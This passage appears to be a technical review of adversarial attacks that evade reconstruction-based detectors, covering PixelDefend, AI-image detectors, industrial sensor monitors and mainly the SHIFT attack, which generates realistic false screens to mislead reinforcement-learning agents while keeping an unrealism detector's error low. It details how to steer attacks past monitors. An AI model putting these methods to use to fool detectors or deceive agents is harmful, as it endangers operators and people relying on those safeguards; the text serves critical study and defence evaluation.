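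Song and colleagues had argued that their own defence would be harder to break. PixelDefend also includes a purification step, which looks for a more probable image within a small distance of the input and passes that to the classifier. They gave three reasons to expect an attack on the combined system to fail. Gradients shrank to almost nothing as they passed back through the purification step. Computing an attack was slow, and they found none that worked in roughly ten hours on 100 images. Finally, they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so the changes that make an image more probable should have little in common with those that make the classifier wrong.

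The third reason applies to any attack that has to satisfy a detector and fool another network, including attacks on agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step of length 1 increases the classifier's error as much as possible, another lowers the reconstruction error as much as possible, and the two point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8 between them. Adding the steps together makes only 0.2 of the progress toward each goal that its own step would make alone. If the attacker instead removes from the first step the part that changes the reconstruction error, a step of length 1 in the remaining direction makes 0.6 of the original progress and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged to first order. The conflict slows the attack but blocks it only if the two directions are exactly opposed, which is unlikely when there are thousands of pixels to change.

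*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) worked around PixelDefend's vanishing gradients. With changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, or about 8/255, its attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier behind PixelDefend from 95% to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy against changes of that size, and 70% when they combined a form of PixelDefend with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the classifier's training data. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that adding PixelDefend to a stronger form of adversarial training gave no benefit. However, the attack was designed to change the label the classifier gave the purified image, so the 9% figure does not show how many of the attacked images would have passed the probability test.

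Later detectors also need to be tested against attacks optimised to evade them. A high detection rate on attacks that ignore the detector is weak evidence that it will catch these, and Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence try such attacks first.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The attacks described so far kept their off-manifold noise small enough to pass the detector. An attacker can also move along the manifold, which in theory a good detector can't notice. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) tested whether classifiers are vulnerable to this. It found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, as most researchers had assumed, but it also found adversarial examples on the manifold, even when a generative model only approximated it.

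Classifiers that resisted these on-manifold examples also did better on new clean images, and training on such examples improved their accuracy. This makes sense because a plausible image that the classifier mislabels is much like an ordinary test error, except that it was found by deliberate search. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen exclude such images by requiring an adversarial example to be an image that would not occur naturally, so their success rates don't cover attacks along the manifold.

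Learning the task better protects a classifier against on-manifold changes, but it isn't enough to protect an agent. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the attack succeeds only if the classifier makes a mistake. But when an attacker erases a car in Freeway, moving up is the correct response to the false screen, and even a perfectly trained agent would do it. The harm comes from the difference between the screen the agent sees and the true state of the game, which has no counterpart in classification. Results on classifiers therefore probably understate the harm that on-manifold changes can do to an agent.

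### Detectors of generated images

Researchers also use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated pictures. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which run the diffusion process on the short codes of an autoencoder and decode the result into a picture. The same autoencoder tends to rebuild such a picture more accurately than a real photograph, so a low error suggests a fake, whereas in MagNet a high error indicates an attack. The detector AEROBLADE compares a picture with its reconstruction, using a measure of how different they look to people. Other detectors reconstruct the picture with the diffusion model itself.

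In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two diffusion-based detectors, DIRE and LaRE². They set up each detector for four image generators and tested the resulting 12 versions on sets of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures. The detectors worked reliably on unaltered pictures, but every detector's accuracy fell to nearly 0% when the attacker knew everything about it and could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

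An accuracy close to zero means that the attack reversed the detector's classifications in both halves of the test set. The attacker has to raise AEROBLADE's error to make a generated picture pass as real, which almost any noise should help to do, and lower it to make a real photograph pass as generated. The second task resembles making a falsified screen look normal, and the result shows that a small, invisible change can reduce the error. It is less clear how the attack did this, but smoothing away some fine detail may be enough, because fine detail contributes most to the reconstruction error.

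Jiang and colleagues also tried attacks on detectors unknown to the attacker. They optimised the changes against one detector and tested them on another that used a different method and often a different generator. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about what random guessing would achieve on a set in which half the pictures are real. AEROBLADE scored exactly 50% each time, as it would if it gave every picture the same label.

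Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied AEROBLADE and two related detectors that also need no training. They altered 300 generated pictures and compared them with 100 unaltered real ones. One of their two attacks raises the reconstruction error directly, and the other raises it by pushing the picture's code as far as possible from its original value. Both substantially reduced all three detectors' ability to separate real from generated pictures, even after compression and blurring, and the alterations often worked against other autoencoders too. Because raising the error is easier than lowering it, these results mainly support the first prediction, that faint noise can raise the error sharply, and don't show that an attacker can lower it.

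*Fragile Reconstruction* reports that two standard defences, adversarial training and diffusion-based purification, gave limited protection. Jiang and colleagues blame a weak signal. Real and generated pictures both look natural, and the difference between their reconstruction errors is so small that a perturbation of a few grey levels swamps it. An autoencoder trained on the screens of a single game has an easier task, because clean screens vary less and noise should stand out more. The near-total failure of these detectors therefore suggests that detectors protecting agents may also be vulnerable, but it does not show how well they would perform.

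### Industrial sensors

Autoencoders can check sensor readings as well as pixels. Water networks and power plants send readings from many sensors to a central monitoring system, and an autoencoder that has learned their normal behaviour can raise an alarm when the readings become inconsistent with one another. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an attacker who is already disrupting a water system can hide the disruption by falsifying some of the readings.

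Erba and colleagues tested an autoencoder detector on two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network with 43 sensors, read every 15 minutes, and covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore with 82 sensors, read every second, and covers 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. The detector reconstructs the readings from a short time window and flags an attack when the average squared error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. Without concealment, its recall, the share of time steps during an attack that it flags, was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

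The experiments compared three ways of hiding an attack. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings from the same hour on an earlier day. In an iterative attack, the attacker knows the detector and adjusts individual readings, within their normal ranges, until the reconstruction error falls below the threshold. The third method needs no access to the detector. The attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, feeds it the abnormal ones and sends its output instead, which looks closer to normal. Lower recall in the table means the attack was better hidden.

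| Readings the attacker can falsify | Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors | Replay | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | Iterative | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | Attacker's autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Sensors of one local controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Sensors of one local controller | Iterative | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Sensors of one local controller | Attacker's autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

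Replaying recorded readings from every sensor worked best, although it required no knowledge of the detector and no computation. Like the replayed Freeway screens, the recordings were classified as normal, even though this detector processes several time steps at once.

Partial replays often failed. Even when the attacker could pick the most favourable BATADAL sensors, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 raised average recall above 0.60. Replaying the sensors of one local controller lowered recall on BATADAL but hardly lowered it on WADI. Where a replay failed, the recorded readings were normal in themselves but did not fit the live readings from the other sensors. For example, a recorded tank level might stay constant while a live flow meter shows water flowing in, which is impossible. The other two methods avoid such contradictions. On WADI, the iterative attack reduced recall from 0.68 to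 0.12 with only 4 of the 82 sensors.

Of the methods in these experiments, the attacker's autoencoder is the most similar to SHIFT's detector, since both learn from clean data what the other side will accept. On WADI, the autoencoder attack worked less well than the iterative attack, but it took about 5 milliseconds per time step and needed little data. When Erba and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 5% of the normal WADI readings, about 16 hours' worth, the detector's recall fell to 0.24, lower than when they used the full set. On BATADAL, the autoencoder's output also evaded two detectors with quite different network designs. The attack still worked when the attacker could see only the readings from one controller, but recall then fell only to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

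An attack can still be discovered when recall is low. A 50-hour attack on BATADAL spans 200 readings, and a recall of 0.14 would flag about 28 of them if the alarms were spread evenly over the attacks. One alarm might be enough to make an operator look. The live test on WADI suggests that concealment can eliminate alarms completely, but the test was small. Erba and colleagues repeated five of the recorded disruptions. The detector detected four without concealment and none with either the iterative method or the attacker's autoencoder. These tests assumed that the attacker could falsify every reading, and the team simulated the falsification.

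Unlike collections of photographs, such data come from sensors measuring a physical process that continues from one reading to the next, and some combinations of readings are impossible. If a pump is off, for example, its speed must read zero. The attacker also has to work in real time. But the monitoring system in these experiments sends no commands. The physical damage is already under way, and the falsified readings only hide it. An agent would respond to those readings with an action, which would change the next true state and therefore what the attacker has to falsify next.

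### Detectors that combine several sources

The attacks by Erba and colleagues hid an existing problem. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who cause a wrong decision, which is closer to an attack on an agent. Its main data come from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. The four prediction tasks are to estimate the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The attacker tries to make a worn part look healthy by rescaling the signals from some of the channels and shifting them up or down.

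Their basic detector uses PCA, like the linear autoencoder in the theory. It summarises each operating cycle of the rig in 85 numbers and measures how far these stray along the 8 directions in which normal data vary least. It works well by the usual standards, raising false alarms on 3.2% of clean test data and flagging 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. They also examined combinations of a task and one to four compromised channels. In 64.7% of these combinations, an attacker could change the prediction without any first-order effect on the detector.

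The number of values the attacker can choose, compared with the number of directions the detector checks, explains much of this. The attacker chooses a scale and a shift for each compromised channel, so four channels give eight values. A detector that checks only 4 directions imposes at most four conditions on these values, which leaves some combinations unconstrained. At least 98.9% of the cases had such a blind spot when the detector checked 4 directions or fewer, and none did when it checked all 85. However, a detector that checks all 85 only measures distance from the average and no longer accounts for how normal data vary.

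Where there is no complete blind spot, the attacker looks for the direction with the most harm for the least evidence. Chebolu and colleagues define a margin Γ as the smallest response of the detector that comes with one unit of harm. If the vector b describes the attacker's changes, J is the matrix of the detector's sensitivities to them and u is the gradient of the harm, then

Γ = min ‖J b‖ over all b with u·b = 1

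This form assumes that all the detector's outputs are on the same scale. In an invented example with two possible changes, the prediction is three times as sensitive to the first as to the second, so u = (3, 1), and the detector responds with strength 1 to the first and 0.1 to the second. An attacker who follows the gradient would choose b = (0.3, 0.1), which does one unit of harm and produces a response of 0.30. The best choice is about (0.03, 0.92), which does as much harm with a response of only 0.096, but the overall change is nearly three times as large. As in the worked example on the penalty, the attacker gives up the most damaging direction and makes a larger change where the detector responds less.

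The experiments show this trade-off with one or two compromised channels. Attacks that followed the harm gradient caused the most wrong predictions, but at least 94.8% set off an alarm. Attacks designed to maximize harm per unit of evidence caused wrong predictions in 12% to 17% of cases, depending on how the data were split, and typically set off an alarm about half the time. Attacks along the detector's least sensitive direction, chosen regardless of harm, set off fewer alarms but caused wrong predictions in only 5% to 7% of cases. Such a detector therefore still gives real protection against an informed attacker who controls few channels and has a limited budget.

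The protection the detector gives depends on the decision at stake. With the same two channels and the same detector, the attack changed the accumulator prediction about 160 times as much as the cooler prediction, a difference that a single detection rate can't show. Chebolu and colleagues also tested two neural network detectors, GDN and TranAD. Neither had a complete blind spot, but attacks designed for the task still found 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations of task and channels in each split of the data. Attackers with imperfect copies of the models could still do between about a third and all of the harm possible with full knowledge.

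The margin is an approximation for small changes and is a poor predictor of the damage from larger attacks across different operating states. All the data are recordings, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next reading. A defender can still use the margin to choose which check to add. In a second data set, on crop yields, Chebolu and colleagues found six harmful blind spots among the 31 possible sets of compromised sources. Adding an independent check on fertiliser use left two, and a further check on the area under cultivation removed both.

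## The SHIFT attack step by step

SHIFT, short for "stealthy history-aligned diffusion attack", extends the penalty on reconstruction error to attacks on agents. Sun and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. A diffusion model generates the false screen while the attacker steers it with two gradients, one that makes the victim's choice worse and one that lowers the reconstruction error.

### Which false screens count as realistic

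Sun and colleagues first define a state as valid if at least one policy, even a poor one, has a positive chance of reaching it from the start of the game. For example, a Freeway screen with a score of zero near the end of the game is valid because an agent that never moves would see it.

A state s is realistic if it lies within a threshold distance δ₁ of some valid state s′:

min ‖s′ − s‖₂ ≤ δ₁, over all valid states s′

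The projection of a state s is the valid state nearest to it. Sun and colleagues call a perturbed state semantics-changing if its projection differs from the true state. If several valid states are equally near, at least one of them must differ. Faint PGD noise is usually not semantics-changing, because the nearest valid screen is still the true one. Erasing a car is, because the result is another screen that the game could show.

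The definition requires a difference, but that difference need not affect what the agent should do. For example, shifting a car by one pixel in a distant lane produces another valid screen, but no sensible agent would act differently. The attack therefore also needs policy guidance to make the change harmful.

A perturbed state has history alignment if its projection has a positive probability of coming next after the last k screens the agent observed. The observed screens have trajectory faithfulness if the sum of their distances from the true states over the last k steps is below a second threshold. An agent without access to the true state can check only history alignment.

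Nobody can compute the distance to the nearest valid state for a game like Freeway, because that would require a list of all valid screens. If each of the ten cars could occupy any of 84 positions across the shrunken screen, the traffic alone would have 84¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, arrangements. Many of these never occur because the cars drive at set speeds, but a recording of clean play contains only a sample of those that do. The attacker knows that the true state is valid, so the distance to it is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest valid state. This limit doesn't help when the scene has changed, because even an ordinary screen with one car missing is 2.8 away from the true state.

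Sun and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a substitute, with the blind spots that the theory predicts. They also turn the constraint into an objective, so the attack lowers the error but never checks the finished screen against the definition's threshold. SHIFT keeps lowering the error of a screen that would already pass, and it shows the victim the finished screen even if the error is still above the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, by contrast, penalized an image only until it passed the detectors.

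### Training on clean play

Before the attack, the attacker trains both networks on clean play. The data for the diffusion model come from a well-trained reference agent that plays the game and sometimes explores other actions, so the recordings cover more situations. The model learns to produce the next screen from the last four screens and the actions that followed them. Given this history, the next screen depends on the rules of the game, not on who is playing. The attacker can therefore train the model without knowing the victim, but needs a new model for each game.

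Each training example starts with a true next screen. The attacker adds random noise of a random strength σ, and the network has to recover the clean screen from the noisy one, the noise level and the history. With the published settings, the noise varies more than the picture in about 60% of examples. Under heavy noise, the network can tell where a moving object should be only from the history. For example, a car that has been at positions 40, 41, 42 and 43 should next appear at 44. In one example out of ten, the attacker withholds the history, so the same network also learns to denoise without it.

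The model uses a design called EDM. Sun and colleagues adapted the version that Eloi Alonso and colleagues had used to simulate Atari games. The model is in effect a denoising autoencoder that handles many noise levels and takes the history as an additional input.

The unrealism detector is a separate autoencoder trained only on clean screens, and it scores one screen at a time. Sun and colleagues list detailed settings for the diffusion model but none for the autoencoder, so the length of its latent code, which affects what it can reconstruct, is unknown. The training data for both networks may also include too few of the situations that a victim gets into under attack, because a competent player rarely meets them. In those situations, even the true screens may have a high reconstruction error.

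### Generating one false screen

To falsify one observation, the diffusion model starts from pure noise and takes five denoising steps. Write x₅ for the noise, x₀ for the finished perturbed state, τ for the history and D for the denoising network. In the published algorithm, the step from x_i to x_{i−1} has four parts:

1. The model denoises x_i all the way to a finished picture x̂, without any attack.
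2. Policy guidance changes the unfinished picture to x_i − Γ₂∇Q(s_t, π(x̂)). The gradient shows how each pixel of x̂ affects the value of the victim's choice, and the number Γ₂ sets the strength.
3. The model denoises the changed picture once with the history and once without, and mixes the results: x_{i−1} = Γ₁D(x_i, τ) + (1 − Γ₁)D(x_i).
4. Realism guidance subtracts the gradient of the reconstruction error, ∇‖x_{i−1} − AE(x_{i−1})‖₂, from x_{i−1}.

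The first part is necessary because the victim was trained on ordinary screens, so its reaction to something close to static would be meaningless. The preview x̂ is a rough estimate of the finished screen, so the attacker can use it to estimate how the victim would react to that screen.

The second part always evaluates Q at the true state s_t. In the Freeway example, with a car about to pass, waiting has a Q-value of 17.9 and moving up has 17.1. The attacker wants to change the false screen so that the victim moves up. But a DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and a tiny change to one pixel almost never affects which action that is. The gradient of Q(s_t, π(x̂)) is therefore zero nearly everywhere.

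An attack has to smooth the victim's choice, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how theirs does. One common way is to turn the victim's estimates into probabilities. If the victim moves up with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise waits, the average value is 0.2 × 17.1 + 0.8 × 17.9 = 17.74. At a probability of 0.5, it is 17.5. Making the victim more likely to move up lowers the average, which now has a useful gradient.

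The third part keeps the false screen consistent with the history. The published schedule sets Γ₁ to 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over the five steps, so the history has little influence at first and more later. Many image generators use a weight above 1 to strengthen the effect of the condition. SHIFT's weights are below 1 and weaken it, which presumably leaves policy guidance more room to change the scene. These weights average two denoised versions of the screen, which could produce half-faded cars where the versions differ. The two versions should be nearly the same at the last steps, though, because little noise remains.

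Policy guidance makes the fourth part necessary. Its gradient combines every pixel change that would make the victim more likely to move up. Some of these changes fade out the approaching car, which moves the image towards another ordinary screen. Others add a faint pattern that exploits the network's oversensitivity, and the theory suggests that this off-manifold component makes up most of the gradient in a typical network.

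An ideal denoiser would immediately remove the pattern, but a real one is trained to remove random noise of a certain strength. That strength is very low at the last steps, so a stronger or more regular pattern may survive. Sun and colleagues add realism guidance because the policy gradient may move the image away from realistic states. They also found that stronger policy guidance made the attack more successful but raised the reconstruction error.

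### The theorem behind policy guidance

Sun and colleagues support the combination of history and policy guidance with a theorem. It concerns the classic type of diffusion model, known as DDPM, which draws each next picture from a normal distribution with a mean μ_i that the network computes and a preset variance σ_i². According to the theorem, policy guidance only shifts the mean:

p(x_{i−1} | x_i, Q, τ) = N( μ_i − σ_i² ∇log Q(s_t, π(x_i)), σ_i² I )

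The proof uses Bayes' rule to weight each candidate for the next picture by the ratio Q(s_t, π(x_{i−1})) / Q(s_t, π(x_i)), treating Q-values as probabilities. Over a short step, the logarithm of this ratio is nearly linear. Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean by the variance times the slope and changes nothing else. This shift would favour screens that lead to good decisions, so Sun and colleagues reverse its sign.

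In the result, the history affects only μ_i and the victim affects only the gradient, so the attacker can train one diffusion model for a game and use it against any victim. Sun and colleagues call the attack policy-agnostic for this reason, although the attacker still needs the victim's policy and Q-function during the attack. Sun and colleagues chose the guidance strength separately for each environment and, in three of the six, for each group of defences. On Freeway, Γ₂ was 6 against an undefended DQN agent and the two diffusion-based defences, and 4.5 against the other defences. In the driving simulator, it was 0.5.

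The separation is a less significant finding than it seems because it results from an approximation in the proof. The proof replaces a probability in Bayes' rule that could depend on the history with a Q-value that is independent of it.

The logarithm causes another difficulty, which Sun and colleagues don't discuss. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so an agent that expects to lose has a negative Q-value, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Small positive Q-values are also a problem, because the gradient of log Q is ∇Q/Q. The same ∇Q therefore has a hundred times the effect at Q = 0.1 as at Q = 10.

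The algorithm avoids both problems by using the gradient of Q itself. The proof would justify this if it weighted each candidate by e^(−λQ) instead of Q, where λ is a positive constant. This weight is positive for every Q-value and is larger for lower Q-values. The same steps then shift the mean by −σ_i²λ∇Q.

The algorithm also differs from the theorem in using only five denoising steps, which makes each step long and the straight-line approximation rougher. It applies the gradient before denoising, whereas the theorem adds the gradient to the denoised mean. The algorithm's order should suit the attacker better, since Zhang and colleagues' analysis of guided denoising suggests that a denoiser applied after an off-manifold change can remove part of it. The theorem does not cover realism guidance, which is supported only by experiments.

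### True history or falsified history

SHIFT has two versions, which use the same networks and guidance but give the diffusion model different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true screens from the last four steps, along with the agent's actions. SHIFT-I uses the screens that the agent observed, including earlier falsified ones.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. The car should brake. SHIFT-O shows the agent the present scene with only the pedestrian removed. SHIFT-I shows it an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. In both cases the agent keeps going and hits the pedestrian.

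In the Freeway example, SHIFT-O draws an extra car on the screen, and the chicken loses time waiting for it. SHIFT-I shows part of an imaginary game in which the way ahead is clear, so the chicken moves up into a real car.

Predicting from the true history keeps each false screen close to the truth, but it also makes a falsified object hard to maintain. If SHIFT-O draws a car at one step, the true history at the next step doesn't contain it, so nothing in the model's input leads it to draw the car farther along the lane. Policy guidance has to create the car again, perhaps somewhere else. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that objects that suddenly appear or vanish can break history alignment, and that a victim with enough knowledge of the environment could notice this.

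SHIFT-I doesn't have this problem, since an invented car becomes part of the history and the model carries it forward like any other. The price is that the imaginary game drifts away from the real one. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation could expose the attack if it came in time. They consider the attack realistic even so, because over a short stretch the harm may be done before the agent learns that it was misled. (They argue more generally that no current attack combines changed content, history alignment and trajectory faithfulness.)

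SHIFT-I leaves the agent's most recent action out of the history when it generates a misleading screen. If that action was to stay put, a model given this action would draw the chicken in the same place, but a model without it may draw the chicken one position higher, which gives policy guidance more screens to choose from. An agent that remembers its own action could notice that the chicken's movement doesn't match it. The definition of history alignment arguably rules out such a screen, because it takes the agent's policy into account, and a fixed policy determines which action followed the last screen. The published training procedure withholds either the whole history or none of it, so the model is never trained on a history that lacks just one action.

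### Choosing the moment and keeping up

Earlier attacks such as PGD usually falsify every observation. SHIFT can limit itself to a fraction ξ of the steps, and it picks those where the agent has most to lose. It measures this with a quantity from an earlier paper on defences, the gap between the best and the worst action in the true state:

ω(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

If moving down is worth 17.8 in the Freeway example, the gap is 17.9 − 17.1 = 0.8. On a clear road the three actions might be worth 18.0, 17.9 and 17.8, a gap of 0.2. With ξ = 0.25, SHIFT attacks at step t if it has made fewer than t/4 attacks and the gap is in the top quarter of those seen so far. A game of Freeway has about 2,000 decisions, so SHIFT would make at most about 500 attacks. The rule doesn't require knowledge of the future, but it measures only how much the choice of action matters, not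 whether any plausible screen would lead the victim to the worst action.

The fraction ξ means different things for the two versions. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true screen. SHIFT-I can't, because the true screen wouldn't match the falsified history, so it keeps generating screens from that history, using the agent's real actions but no policy guidance. At ξ = 0.25, SHIFT-O falsifies at most about a quarter of the observations, while SHIFT-I steers the agent at a similar share of steps and also replaces the screens in between. The amount of interference therefore differs between the two versions even when ξ is the same.

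The five denoising steps take 25 runs of the diffusion network, with 15 for the previews (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and 10 for denoising with and without the history. On a workstation with an RTX 3090 graphics card, Sun and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per false screen, compared with about 5 seconds for a DDPM and 0.02 seconds for PGD with ten iterations.

They consider a delay of 0.2 seconds short enough for real-time attacks, but that depends on how often the victim makes decisions. In an Atari game at normal speed, an agent that decides once every four frames makes a decision every 0.07 seconds, so the attack would fall behind. In an experiment, the game waits for the attack to finish. An agent that decides five times a second or less would leave enough time, and faster hardware would shorten the delay.

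### The realism step under scrutiny

The following points come from working through the published formulas and are not findings by Sun and colleagues. Their released code may resolve some of them.

The algorithm has an adjustable strength for policy guidance but not for realism guidance, which subtracts the unscaled gradient of the reconstruction error. For a linear autoencoder, this error is the distance from a flat space, and the gradient of a distance always has length 1. Each correction therefore moves the picture by 1 towards the flat space, however near it already is. The step overshoots when the error is below 1 and increases the error when it is below 0.5. For example, an error of 3 falls to 2, an error of 0.8 falls to 0.2 on the other side of the flat space, and an error of 0.3 rises to 0.7.

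A good denoiser might leave an error of 0.03, which would grow to 0.97. A smaller step near the flat space would prevent this. For instance, a single step of half the gradient of the squared error would bring the error to zero.

Sun and colleagues found that realism guidance lowered the error in practice, so the overshoot can't have dominated their experiments. The code may use a smaller step size than the printed algorithm, or the errors before correction may have been large. A real autoencoder also isn't linear, and the length of its gradient can differ from 1. Still, the errors they report for SHIFT on Freeway average about 1, which is close to the range where the step size matters.

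The effect of a step also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 is about a third of the change that erases a car. If they run from 0 to 255, erasing the car takes a change of about 720, so a step of length 1 has almost no effect. The diffusion model's settings assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for pixel values, which suggests a small range.

The paper also leaves unclear which picture the detector scores. The formula in the main text applies the detector to the unfinished picture, while the algorithm applies it to the denoiser's output, which is an estimate of the clean screen. At the first steps, this estimate is an average over many possible screens, with cars smeared across several positions, but the autoencoder was trained only on sharp screens.

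Samplers of this type normally move only part of the way to the denoiser's output and leave some noise in the picture. If SHIFT's code does this, the detector's input is noisy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of 7,056 pixels has a length of about 42, so a correction of length 1 would be tiny by comparison. Whether or not the code leaves noise in, the last correction is the most important, because the picture is then nearly finished and no denoising follows.

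Realism guidance can also do harm by itself if the autoencoder fails to rebuild something the agent needs. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds everything on the Pong screen except the ball from the earlier example. The quickest way to lower the error is then to fade the ball, and a step of length 1 changes each of its four pixels by 0.5. This reduces the contrast from 0.6 to 0.1, so the ball almost vanishes without any policy guidance. The correction would then serve both of the attacker's aims, and a low reconstruction error would be a sign that the ball is missing. Running the attack with realism guidance alone would show whether this happens.

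## Experiments on attacked agents: success and measured realism

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on agents in seven environments and measured how much return each victim lost. In most environments, the victims lost nearly all their return. The researchers also compared the reconstruction error of SHIFT's false screens with that of other attacks on Freeway, and SHIFT's errors were the lowest. However, Freeway was the only game with a full comparison of errors, and the defences were most effective there.

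### The victims and their defences

The environments are four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner), the shooting game Doom, city traffic in the AirSim driving simulator, and a simpler driving task called Highway. For every environment except Highway, the paper specifies that the agent sees one grey image of 84 by 84 pixels at a time. Most victims are DQN agents, but the victims on Highway and in one set of Pong tests learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values.

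Three of the five defences change how the agent trains. SA-DQN adds a penalty when small changes in the observation alter the agent's choice. WocaR-DQN also estimates the worst-case return and gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most. CAR-DQN tries to reduce the largest error in the agent's value estimates, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error.

The other two defences, DMBP and DP-DQN, clean each observation with a diffusion model. Yang and Xu (2024) designed DMBP for agents that learn from stored data instead of by trial and error. Sun and colleagues attach it to a trained agent, where it estimates the true state from the current observation and the last four. In Sun and Zheng's DP-DQN, the agent plans for the worst of several cleaned candidates. Sun and Zheng also worked on SHIFT, so they were attacking their own defence and are unlikely to have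 configured it badly.

The paper reports its main results as averages over 10 runs, but the actual number may be smaller. A Freeway return is a whole number of crossings, so an average of 10 runs should end in an odd digit about half the time. All 24 averages for attacked agents on Freeway end in an even digit, as they would with five runs. The runs also appear to be repeated games by the same trained agent, since the undefended agent scored exactly 680 in every clean game of BankHeist and 13,500 in every clean game of RoadRunner. If so, the published spreads don't include variation between trained agents.

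### How much return the victims lost

The table gives average returns for undefended DQN agents and for agents defended by DMBP. SHIFT attacks every step, except in the last column, where SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the steps.

| Environment | No attack, no defence | SHIFT-O, no defence | SHIFT-I, no defence | SHIFT-O, DMBP | SHIFT-I, DMBP | SHIFT-O on a quarter of steps, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
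| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 | −9.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 54 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 0 | 4,300 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −318.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 | 65.4 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 22.8 |

Without a defence, the Pong agent went from winning every point to losing every point. The other defences did no better than DMBP in Pong when SHIFT attacked every step.

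Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers returns in various environments by more than 50%. Their results cover 144 combinations of six environments, six victims (one without a defence and five with one), two versions of SHIFT and two attack rates. In 118 of these, the attacked agent earns less than half the return of an undefended agent that is not attacked. The claim therefore holds for most of the results, but 16 of the 26 exceptions are among the 24 combinations on Freeway. With DMBP, the drop there is 35% under SHIFT-O and 44% under SHIFT-I, but only 9% when SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the steps. Neither version halved the return of SA-DQN or WocaR-DQN on Freeway at either rate.

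Percentage drops in return are also hard to compare across games. A Pong agent whose return falls from 21 to 0 has lost 100% of it but still ties its opponent. In Freeway, always moving up earns about 21 crossings, or 62% of the clean return. An attack that only made the screen useless would therefore reduce a sensible agent's return by about 38%, and a larger drop requires steering the agent into bad choices. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP all ended within two crossings of 21 when SHIFT-O attacked every step. SHIFT-I did steer DP-DQN into bad choices, and it made only 10.6 crossings.

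The baseline is another difficulty. Among the DQN agents, the paper reports a return without an attack only for the undefended one, but a defence can itself lower the return. One version of Sun and Zheng's defence made about 29 crossings in clean games, and DP-DQN made 30.0 in the new experiments under the weakest PGD attack. With a baseline of 30, the drop to 21.8 under SHIFT-O is 27% instead of 36%. In AirSim, CAR-DQN scored 0.9 under SHIFT-O, far less than the undefended agent's 9.8. Perhaps SHIFT-O exploits that defence, or perhaps the CAR-DQN agent already drove badly without an attack.

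Some of the Doom averages do not describe a typical game. WocaR-DQN averaged −38.4 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of its steps, with a standard deviation of 202.3. Eight games at 65 and two at −375 would give similar figures, an average of −23 and a standard deviation of 186. The attack probably failed in most games and ruined a few, which could still be unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

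### Attacking fewer steps

DMBP's results at several attack rates help to explain how the two versions do their damage.

| Game and version | 15% of steps | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SHIFT-O | −0.6 | −9.8 | −12.6 | −14.0 |
| Pong, SHIFT-I | −20.4 | −20.2 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, SHIFT-O | 31.6 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.0 |
| Freeway, SHIFT-I | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 19.2 |

SHIFT-O does more harm the more often it attacks. At low rates, most of the history that DMBP uses is genuine, so the denoiser can use it to restore a car that was there a moment ago and has vanished. When every screen is false, DMBP has no genuine history to use.

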